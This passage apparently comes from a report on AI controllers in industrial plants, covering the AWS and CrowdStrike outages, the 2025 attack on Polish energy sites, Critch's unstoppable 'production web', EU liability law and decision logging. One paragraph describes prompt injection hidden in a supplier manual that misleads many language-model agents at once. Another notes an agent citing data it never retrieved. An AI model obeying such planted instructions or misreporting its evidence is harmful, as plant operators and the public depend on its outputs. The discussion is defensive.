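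That night, one copy ran unusually slowly. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry point, another copy was putting a much newer list into use. The slow copy had made its check too long ago to notice the newer list, so it overwrote that list with its old one. The other copy then ran a routine clean-up that deleted very old lists, including the one now in use. This left DynamoDB's main entry point without any addresses. The programs could not repair the damage, so people had to do it by hand.

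Engineers found the cause within an hour and restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. Customers' servers that were already running stayed healthy, but the system for starting new ones had lost track of its machines. It tried to register them all again, which took so long that registrations expired and went back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually slowed the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. Later that morning, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service, so engineers switched off that automation too.

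An industrial controller in the cloud might have kept running through the outage, or it might have stopped because it needed DynamoDB or happened to restart that night. Either way, PLCs on site could have held their last setpoints. But a cooling setpoint chosen at midnight may be wrong by noon, so the site would also need a time limit after which it returns to local rules, like the one suggested earlier for buildings.

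A backup in another region may also be less independent than it looks. For about an hour and a half, customers around the world could not use one type of login to run queries on Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, because the software relied on a system in Northern Virginia. AWS's support site switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users. Its designers had planned for the account system to stop responding, but it returned wrong information instead. A plant's fallback can have the same weakness if it starts only when the cloud controller stops responding.

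### A faulty update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that made about 8.5 million Windows devices crash and restart repeatedly. Microsoft counted these as under 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, but the crashes caused major disruption at hospitals and airlines.

The file contained new rules for detecting suspicious activity. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one rule needed 21 pieces of information, but the program on each computer supplied a list of only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list. Because the program ran in the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

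Several layers of testing missed the mismatch. Earlier rules had accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never read that field, and the automated test cases accepted any value there too. A validator checked the new file before release, but it was built on the assumption that the program would supply 21 inputs. A validator for a plant controller can fail in the same way, as in the earlier example of a simulation that overestimated a weakened pump. If 40 sites use the same validator, its error affects all of them.

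CrowdStrike classed the file as configuration data, which it could change without releasing a new version of the program. The program had gone through Microsoft's certification tests, but only with the rule files current at the time. A learned controller's policy is also data, a set of numbers that a fixed program reads. An operating company that carefully tests new programs but quickly approves new policies, limits or prompts would have the same gap in its testing.

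CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage. The incident is a good reason to slow updates down, but not to refuse them. Some of the devices that attackers used in Poland the following year had known security flaws that had gone unfixed for long periods.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer emergency teams, describes how they did it.

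The attackers targeted the substations that connect the farms to the grid. These usually have no staff, and engineers manage them remotely. Each had a remote-login gateway that anyone on the internet could reach and that required only a password. Companies in the industry often use the same accounts and passwords at many sites, so one stolen password could have opened several gateways. The attackers later erased the gateways' settings, and CERT Polska could not recover complete logs.

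Much of the equipment inside still had its default password. At most of the farms, the attackers loaded corrupted software onto the controllers that communicate with the local grid company, making the controllers restart endlessly. They had automated at least part of the attack, which worked through the devices in order of network address. The grid company could no longer control the farms remotely, but they kept generating electricity.

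Attackers hit a combined heat and power plant that supplies about 50,000 people the same morning. Its steam turbine stopped, and staff at first blamed contractors who were working there. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about similar events elsewhere. Its investigation took more than three months and led through what CERT Polska's head, Marcin Dudek, called "infrastructure that was assumed to be isolated" (Help Net Security, *Previously unseen entry vector used to breach Polish energy plant*, 2026).

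That infrastructure was a private mobile network that the grid company used to reach its equipment. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs the route:

1. The attackers entered a wind farm through its gateway and took over a mobile router there.
2. The router connected them to the private network, where any device could contact any other.
3. They found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password.
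4. That controller also had a connection to the plant's own control network, which they explored for a week.
5. They switched the plant's PLCs to stop mode and locked them with passwords.

The plant's operators reset the PLCs and reloaded their programs from backups while the attackers were still in the network. Customers lost neither heat nor power, but the resets deleted the PLCs' logs, which made the investigation harder.

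CERT Polska attributes the December attacks to a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group.

### What delegation changes for an attacker

The Polish attackers entered through logins meant for remote work. A controller that ran on site and rarely needed instructions could let a company keep such logins closed most of the time. But engineers would still want access to take over control or make repairs, and the controller's supplier might want its own connection for updates, so the company could easily end up with more routes into the plant than before.

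An attacker can also mislead a controller without taking it over. A forged humidity reading would affect the controller as the drifting sensor did in the Swedish kiln, except that the attacker could choose the size and timing of the error. Balance checks would still help unless the attacker forged every reading the checks use. Tampering with training data is slower, but it could put the same flaw into every site's next update.

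Language-model agents can also fail at many sites because of a document they all read. An instruction hidden in a supplier's manual, for example, could reach agents at every plant that uses the equipment. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that a single malicious prompt can make all agents built on the same model fail together, and that the result can look like genuine agreement. An operator may be reassured when 40 agents classify an alarm as harmless, but if they all use the same model, their agreement provides little more evidence than one agent's assessment.

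### Official guidance

The December 2025 guidance from CISA, Australia's cybersecurity agency and their partners covers accidents as well as attacks. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and the skills that staff may lose.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task, or whether an established method would do.
3. Set up governance, with clear responsibilities and thorough testing.
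4. Build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

The guidance warns that a model can drift, or become less accurate, when the production process changes or new data differ from the training data. It recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs, setting safe operating bounds and testing the model regularly. A company with many sites can also compare them, because a model that drifts at one site will stand out from the others. The comparison won't help if every site changes to the same new raw material in the same month.

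CISA and its partners advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Their guidance also suggests thresholds at which a person has to intervene, which would be workable for a controller like the one at Yokkaichi. Requiring a person to approve every action would rule that controller out, since nobody can sensibly approve valve movements all day.

To help systems fail safely, the guidance recommends planning how to bypass or replace the AI, in addition to returning to non-AI control. Companies should also ask suppliers whether a product can run on site without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. The AWS disruption shows why the purchase contract should address this.

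The guidance recommends designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. These designs suit software that only monitors equipment or gives advice. But a controller in the cloud has to send setpoints back to the plant, so engineers need to restrict that connection as much as possible.

The guidance advises against using language models for safety decisions. It describes them as typically belonging in business systems, possibly working on data exported from the plant, and places predictive models closer to the equipment, for tasks such as detecting faults early. In the Imperial and Hamburg design, a language model proposes setpoints and no person approves them, which would go well beyond the guidance.

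Official advice after the Polish attack deals with ordinary network security but applies equally to a site with an AI controller. CERT Polska recommends stopping devices on a private mobile network from contacting each other unless they need to. A company that cannot verify the network's security should trust it no more than the internet. CERT Polska found in surveys that open configurations like the one the attackers used were common in Poland. CISA and the US Department of Energy urged companies to change default passwords immediately and to make suppliers enforce such changes, according to *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*.

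### A production chain that nobody can stop

After the October disruption, AWS switched off the two DNS programs worldwide until it could fix them. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has argued that companies could collectively lose the ability to switch off their automated systems, even if each one delegated sensibly. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes scenarios in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person, company or machine is the cause.

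In the production story, companies hand more and more decisions to software because it makes them more efficient, and competitors have to follow or lose business. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Stopping one company then achieves little. If a manager shut down an automated smelter because of a worrying pattern in its orders, the ore would go to another smelter. Stopping all the companies would cut off goods that people depend on.

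Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it continues regardless of which companies or machines carry out each part. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, commented as tkgilbert that market structure, such as monopolies, regulation and unions, explains the process more than the actions of particular firms do.

The best reply to Critch is that competition alone does not explain why people would lose out. A company whose software served its shareholders could be as automated and efficient as the others and trade in the same network, and its profits would still go to people. People would lose out only if some of the software pursued goals its owners did not want, and engineers could treat that as a fault in the software. In the gradual version of the scenario, governments would also have years to notice and respond.

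The reply is convincing about shareholders but weaker about everyone else. A factory that pollutes a river can serve its owners well, and a competitor that pays for cleaner production may lose business. Governments deal with this by applying the same rules to every company. That becomes harder if enforcing a rule would interrupt supplies of food or power, so the dispute depends largely on whether stopping production remains practical.

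Only some of the steps towards the extinction scenario can be tested with today's evidence. So far, people have kept the ability to stop and restart the systems described here. Operators at Yokkaichi can switch the learned controller off, and operators at the Polish heat plant restored it from backups. Staff also set the terms for Walmart's negotiating chatbot. However, these examples involve individual companies, and Critch is concerned with what happens when many companies depend on each other.

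In a better test, a whole supply chain, such as a mine, a railway and a port, would switch off its automatic scheduling for a day and work by telephone, recording how much it delivered and what it cost. If the same drill became harder every year, this would support Critch's argument. Regulators could also check whether companies that keep manual alternatives lose customers to those that don't.

### Limiting the spread

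CrowdStrike now sends its rule files to a small group of computers first, then to successively larger groups, and gives customers more control over when they receive them. This works very well for faults that cause an immediate crash, but slower faults are harder to catch.

Suppose an update has a fault with a 5% chance of appearing at any given site on any given day. The company runs the update at one of its 40 sites for a week, then at five sites for another week. This gives 42 site-days of testing, so the chance of seeing the fault before the update reaches the other 35 sites is 1 − 0.95⁴², or about 88%. A fault that appears only in hot weather would get through a January trial however many sites took part. The first group should therefore include sites with different climates and equipment, and someone has to watch for problems that set off no alarm.

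Local operation limits the damage from a lost connection, as it did at the Polish wind and solar farms. A company can test local operation by deliberately disconnecting a site, with staff present, for at least 14 and a half hours, the length of the AWS disruption. Each site also needs backups of its PLC programs stored where an attacker on the network cannot reach them. When the connection returns, sites should reconnect at staggered times to avoid overloading the service they depend on.

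Using different designs at different sites reduces the number of sites that one flaw can stop. If 20 sites use one controller and 20 use another, a flaw in either stops 20 sites instead of 40. But the company has to train staff on both controllers, maintain both and fix the flaws in both. It also learns about each one more slowly, because 20 sites take twice as long as 40 to build up the same running time.

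Using different designs prevents a shared failure only if they differ in the part that fails. Two controllers from different suppliers could still stop together if both depended on the same cloud region, and a language model that checks another agent's work may repeat its mistakes if both use the same underlying model. Using different passwords costs much less than using different controllers. At some Polish substations, the computer that ran the operators' screen had its own administrator password, which the attackers failed to break, and they left the computer undamaged.

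## Who answers when a machine runs the process

If one supplier's faulty update stopped 40 sites, up to 40 operating companies would have to explain the stoppage to customers and regulators, although none of them wrote the software. Answering for a failure can mean having had a duty to prevent the harm, paying for it, being punished, or having to explain what happened, and these do not always fall on the same party. A company may have to pay for damage that it took reasonable care to prevent, and an employee may lose their job over an accident that investigators trace mainly to the company.

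### An overfill in March 2027

Suppose the solvent tank from the earlier examples stands at a chemical plant in an EU country. In this invented case, four parties have a part in what goes wrong:

- The operating company owns the plant and holds its permit. It has not tested the tank's high-level trip for two years, and the trip no longer works.
- The supplier trained the learned controller that sets the flow into the tank, and delivered it in late January 2027. Its simulator never included a drifting level sensor.
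- The integrator, an engineering firm, connected the controller to the plant. It wired the high-level alarm to the same sensor that the controller reads.
- The supervisor is an operator who works for the operating company at a remote operations centre in another country and watches 12 sites.

One night in March, the level sensor reads further and further below the true level, so the controller keeps adding solvent. At 1:10 am, monitoring software notifies the supervisor that the flows in and out do not match the level reading. The supervisor gets about 140 notices in a 12-hour shift, or one every five minutes, and closes this one. At 2:00 am the tank overflows. The vapour injures a lorry driver at the gate, and solvent runs into a stream.

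Any one of the four could have prevented the spill, so each can blame the other three.

### Who answered for Taum Sauk

People made all the decisions at the Taum Sauk reservoir, but the authorities still held the company, AmerenUE, responsible rather than the operator filling the reservoir. AmerenUE agreed to pay a $15 million federal fine, the Associated Press reported (Lieb, 2007). The company's lawyers and some members of Missouri's utility commission questioned whether the state could also penalise it, because the federal government regulated the plant.

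The state commission investigated anyway and heard 13 witnesses. Its report called the breach "entirely avoidable" and a "management failure", according to Water Power Magazine. It found that AmerenUE had organised its plants so that nobody was in overall charge and crucial information did not reach the people who needed it. The commission told the company to appoint a safety officer for its whole system, set up a whistleblower programme and put one person in charge of supervision at the rebuilding site. It also ruled that customers would pay none of the cost of the accident or the rebuilding, leaving the company, and presumably its insurers, to pay.

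The federal regulator adopted the explanation given by the three engineers it had appointed. In *FERC Response to the Taum Sauk Embankment Breach*, Mahoney, the regulator's deputy director of dam safety, lists the near absence of visual monitoring among the main root causes.

The state commission had itself approved running the plant without staff at night. In 1963, a union asked for operators on site around the clock, which would have cost about $80,000 a year. Three commissioners sided with the company, and the commission ruled that the plant was not inherently dangerous. Lieb reports that the only dissenter, William Barton, would have required night staff at least until experience showed that the plant could run automatically without endangering the public.

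Barton's condition would probably not have helped, although it sounds sensible. By 2004 the plant had run for four decades, long enough to satisfy almost anyone, and then AmerenUE replaced the level gauges. A regulator who relaxes a staffing rule because of a good record also needs to decide which changes to the plant would bring the rule back.

### The driver of the runaway train

The punishment after the BHP runaway did not match the official explanation. The ATSB found that the driver had left out a critical step, but most of its findings concern BHP. The connector that came apart was one of 12 on trial. BHP's risk assessment did not list the brake procedure as a critical control, so the company's checks of those controls never tested whether the procedure worked. The driver was working a series of seven night shifts and was probably tired enough for it to affect performance, although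 the ATSB did not conclude that fatigue contributed to the runaway.

BHP reportedly dismissed the driver well before the ATSB published these findings in March 2022. By law, the ATSB does not assign blame, and courts cannot use its reports as evidence. These rules encourage witnesses to speak openly, but a finding in an employee's favour may come too late to save a job, or may not count in legal proceedings. BHP bore much of the financial loss because it owned the train and the track.

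The person closest to the equipment thus fared differently in the two cases. At Taum Sauk, the company's emails showed that it had known about the bad readings for weeks. On the train, one identifiable person had missed a single action, and it took much longer to show why the procedure had made that mistake likely.

### Machinery and AI rules in Europe

European law puts most of the duty to prevent harm on companies. Under the Seveso III Directive, a company that stores large quantities of dangerous chemicals must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents. If the solvent store is large enough for the directive to apply, the operating company keeps this duty no matter what software it buys or where its supervisor works.

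Suppliers are subject to product law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027, so the old directive is still in force in December 2026. IBF Solutions lists the January date as a correction from 14 January.

The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, according to the European Parliament. Intertek (2025), a certification firm, points out that the regulation does not define this term. A policy that engineers froze before installation no longer evolves in the ordinary sense, but Intertek argues that the term covers more than many technologists would assume.

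The supplier of the tank's controller could probably avoid this assessment anyway. The controller sets the flow, but only the separate trip, which is meant to prevent an overfill, performs a safety function. A trip that uses machine learning might need outside assessment, although lawyers could dispute whether a trip on a chemical tank is a machinery component.

The regulation also has rules for supervising autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless forklifts. CEMA, the European farm-machinery association, describes a supervisor who receives information and alerts from the machine and can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. These rules rely on a person being available to respond. They would not cover the tank, which does not move, so the regulation sets no limit on supervising 12 chemical sites from one desk.

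The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has stricter duties for high-risk systems, but few of these duties will apply directly to industrial machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, postponed them and changed which products they cover. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

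Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that machinery has moved to a part of the Act where fewer obligations apply. EUROGIP adds that the European Commission must instead write the requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer should then need one assessment instead of two.

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, published in Social Europe, calls the wait a "two-year limbo", in which no binding rules on matters such as training data apply to AI safety components in machinery. The gap is somewhat smaller than this suggests, because from January 2027 self-evolving safety components will still need outside assessment, and their makers will have to provide for the components' decisions to be recorded.

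The EU AI Act will cover critical infrastructure, among other uses, from December 2027, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act's list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical tanks in general. The 2026 changes also narrowed the definition of "safety component", so that AI that only assists users or optimises performance is not automatically high-risk unless its failure would endanger health or safety (Mondaq, *EU AI Act*).

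That exception could matter more than the rule. If the same supplier's controller ran a town's waterworks, the supplier would call it an optimiser, but a regulator could reply that a failure might leave people with unsafe water. If the regulator was right, the supplier would have to design the controller so that people could monitor, override and stop it, and the company using it would have to assign competent people with the authority to do so. This oversight depends on a person recognising a bad decision, which earlier experiments suggest is optimistic. For a large company, breaking these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

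### Who pays the lorry driver

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud-based software. The supplier delivered the tank's controller in January 2027, so the directive applies. If the supplier had delivered it in November 2026, the 1985 directive would apply, and lawyers could argue about whether software was a product.

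Liability under the directive does not depend on fault. The lorry driver has to show an injury, a defect in the product and a causal link between them, but not that anybody was careless. Proving a defect in a neural network would be very hard for an injured person, so the directive helps in two ways. First, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. Second, the court can presume the defect, or its link to the injury, in certain conditions:

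- the supplier refuses to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use
- technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant has shown that the defect or the link is likely

The supplier could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the controller responded correctly to a false reading and that the sensor was at fault. The driver could answer that sensors drift in every plant, so people are entitled to expect a controller that can cope with drift. This answer seems strong because the supplier could easily have simulated a drifting sensor.

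The integrator's liability is harder to determine. The directive covers products rather than services, so an integrator that only wired up the controller would usually be liable under contract or for negligence. One that substantially modified the product outside the supplier's control could count as its manufacturer, as could an operating company that retrained the policy on its own data.

The directive would not help the operating company recover the price of its lost solvent, because it covers harm to people but excludes damage to property used only for business. The two companies would have to settle that loss under their contract, and suppliers often limit their liability in such contracts.

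The operating company may also have to compensate the driver under national law, and in some EU countries a company that runs a hazardous plant is liable even if it was not at fault. The operating company must also clean up the stream if its activity is listed in the EU's Environmental Liability Directive. The supervisor will almost certainly pay nothing, because employers normally pay for mistakes their staff make at work.

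Supervising a plant from another country complicates enforcement more than it changes the law. European courts generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, so the operating company cannot choose a more lenient law by moving its supervisor abroad. But the plant's regulator may have no power to inspect a foreign control room or make its staff give evidence. AmerenUE was able to dispute which authority had jurisdiction within one country, and a company with staff in two will have at least as much room to do so.

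### Rules that expect a person at the controls

The US rules for pipeline control rooms assume that the controller is human. They define a "controller" as a qualified individual who monitors and controls a pipeline remotely and has "operational authority and accountability" for it. Earlier sections call this person an operator. The federal pipeline regulator issued the rules in December 2009, but companies did not need written procedures until 2011, after the Marshall rupture.

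Software cannot be a qualified individual, so a pipeline company that installed a learned controller would still need to name a person. If the tank belonged to a US pipeline, the supervisor would be formally accountable for the flow, even though the software had chosen it. But the operating company would have to give the supervisor the information needed for the job, limit working hours, manage alarms and review each human controller's workload at least once a year. A record of 140 notices a shift would therefore count against the company more than against the supervisor.

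Western Australia's 2015 code of practice for autonomous mining is written for machines without drivers. It still relies on people, such as the worker who locks an area before entering it, but does not treat any of them as the driver. A code like this is guidance on how to meet legal duties, not a law.

Under the state's Work Health and Safety Act, in force since March 2022, the company running a workplace, the designers and suppliers of its equipment, and the workers can all have duties at the same time. None of them can transfer a duty to someone else. The state also bans insurance against safety fines, so companies must pay those fines themselves. In the case of the tank, a court applying this law would consider whether each of the four parties did what was reasonably practicable, rather than which one was responsible.

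Under the European rules, the invented case would probably come out like this:

| Party | Duty to prevent harm | Payment | Possible punishment | Duty to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | Run the plant safely and test the trip | The clean-up, and perhaps the driver's claim | Fines or prosecution under national law | Report the accident to the regulator |
| Supplier | Sell a safe product | The driver's claim, if the controller was defective | Fines, if it broke product rules | Disclose evidence if a court orders it |
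| Integrator | Do the wiring with proper care | Its share, if it was negligent | Usually only loss of business | Disclose evidence if a court orders it |
| Supervisor | Take reasonable care | Almost certainly nothing | Dismissal, or prosecution in a grave case | Give evidence as a witness |

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody deserves blame for some actions of learning machines. In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behavior. A machine that learns changes its own rules as it runs, so neither its maker nor its user can predict or control everything it does. Holding them responsible for what they can't predict or control would therefore be unjust. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for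 some of the harm they cause.

The second step applies only partly to the controllers that plants use today. At Yokkaichi, engineers froze the policy before putting it in control, so the plant ran the version they had tested. But some building controllers retrain every day, and nobody can list everything that even a frozen policy would do in conditions outside its training.

The best reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for what a machine does without predicting the particular action. Nobody could have known that the tank would overflow on that night in March, but the supplier knew that sensors drift, the integrator knew that the alarm and the controller shared a sensor, and the operating company knew that it had not tested the trip. Each took a risk that it understood, or should have understood, and people would blame it for taking that risk. Similarly, a company that lets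 untrained staff drive lorries is to blame for a crash even if it did not foresee which lorry would crash or where.

The reply does not fully close the gap. Suppose the supplier had simulated sensor drift, the alarm had its own sensor, the company had tested everything on time, and the controller had still overfilled the tank because of a combination of readings no reasonable engineer would have anticipated. The lorry driver could still receive compensation, because liability for defective products does not depend on fault, but nobody would be to blame. Matthias would count this as a loss. One can also see it as an ordinary accident, like a part that breaks despite good design and inspection. But here someone chose to install a machine whose behaviour they could not fully check, and that choice becomes less reasonable the more often such accidents happen.

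In all the accidents described above, people had clear warnings or failed to run obvious tests. True responsibility gaps look rare so far, and an operating company that claims one should first have to show its test records.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, describes the opposite error, in which someone takes too much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, though the person blamed often had little control. One of her cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A light in the control room showed that a valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed, and much of the blame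 fell on the operators who misread the situation.

The treatment of the BHP driver fits the idea well, if the reports of a dismissal are right. The driver missed one step, but the company had built the brakes and written the procedure. The supervisor at the tank would be even easier to blame, because the log would show a correct warning and the name of the person who clicked to close it.

Elish's critics can point out that people near a machine sometimes do have control and misuse it. The supervisor had 50 minutes between the notice and the overflow. Under the time budget used earlier for a solvent tank, working out the problem and stopping the pump takes about 21 minutes once someone has noticed it. If nobody could blame supervisors, a company could hardly expect them to take warnings seriously. Taum Sauk also shows that the person nearest the machine does not always get the blame.

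Whether it is fair to blame the supervisor depends on what a competent person could have done with the same screen and the same 139 other notices. A company could test this with an unannounced drill that sends the same notice to other supervisors during normal shifts. If eight in ten closed it, dismissing one of them would not make the next overfill less likely. If only one in ten did, the supervisor's mistake would be a better explanation.

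The crumple zone is also a better description of who gets punished than of who pays. Employers and suppliers pay for most of the damage, and official investigators often attribute accidents mainly to organisational causes. Workers' jobs and reputations are less well protected, because an employer can dismiss or blame them long before an investigation ends. The most useful remedy might therefore be for employers to agree not to dismiss anyone over an automated system's failure until independent investigators have reported, except in cases of deliberate harm.

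### Records that let an investigator reconstruct a decision

The critic in Social Europe describes a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a person. No record exists to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault, so the driver cannot prove anything either way. Investigators of the tank overfill would need at least these records to avoid the same problem:

| Record | What it could show |
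|---|---|
| Readings from every sensor, with accurate times | More solvent went in than came out while the level reading stayed steady |
| Version of the policy and program in service | Whether this was the version that the supplier had tested |
| Limits, alarm settings and wiring, with each change and who made it | When the integrator connected the alarm to the shared sensor |
| Actions that the controller considered or proposed, including rejected ones | Whether the controller tried to reduce the flow and a limit blocked it |
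| Commands sent, and how the equipment responded | Whether the valve moved as commanded |
| Notices, approvals and takeovers | What was on the supervisor's screen at 1:10 am and for how long |

With the first three, an investigator can replay the night by feeding the recorded readings into the same version of the policy, which should produce the same flow commands. The investigator can then replace the false level with the true one and run the policy again. If the policy now cuts the flow, it would have worked with a good sensor, and the investigator can turn to the sensor, the shared alarm and the missing training on drift. If it keeps filling, the policy is faulty.

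Storage is not a serious obstacle. Two hundred readings a minute, at eight bytes each, take about 0.84 gigabytes a year. Recording every option takes more space, about a terabyte a year for the cooling controller that compared 100,000 candidates of 12 settings every five minutes. An engineer could instead save the random generator's starting number, which lets the program reproduce the candidates, and store only the chosen action and the best few rejected ones.

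The decisions of language-model agents are harder to replay, since the same prompt can lead to a different answer and a supplier may withdraw the model. The company therefore has to save the prompt, the documents the agent retrieved and the exact output. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence, since GPT-4o cited data it had not retrieved in the greenhouse experiment. A list of the agent's permissions at the time matters more. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulated Swedish sawmill, says in Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn* ("No AI agent detected the faulty sensor") that an agent is exactly as dangerous as its tools allow it to be.

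Tests carried out before installation also leave records, which can show what a supplier knew. If the tank's controller had failed a drift test and the supplier had sold it anyway, the case for punishing the supplier would be much stronger. No settled test of this kind exists for industrial agents. *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reports that a forum in Beijing in the first days of December 2026 covered reliability testing and how agents work together. The forum suggests that its organisers see reliability as an open problem, but it is not evidence that any agent has passed a test. The need for testing may be growing quickly. *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), from Global Times, another state outlet, reports that an official at the same conference claimed more than 30% of China's larger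 manufacturers had adopted AI.

The law does not always require companies to keep records for long enough. The Machinery Regulation requires makers of self-evolving machinery to make it possible to keep data on safety-related decisions for one year and a log of safety software versions for five years. These records are for authorities checking whether the machine meets the rules, so an injured person would have to ask a court for them under the liability directive. The AI Act will require companies that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months.

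Six months of data would have been too little at Taum Sauk, because an investigator would have seen that two gauges disagreed but not that they had matched in early 2005. Even a year of data would have missed the installation of the new gauges. If an instrument can drift, the company should keep the readings from each calibration for as long as the instrument is in service.

The operating company should also keep its own copy of all these records, away from the plant's network. The attackers in Poland erased settings, and the staff who restored the heat plant accidentally deleted logs. A supplier that held the only copy abroad would control the evidence about its own product.
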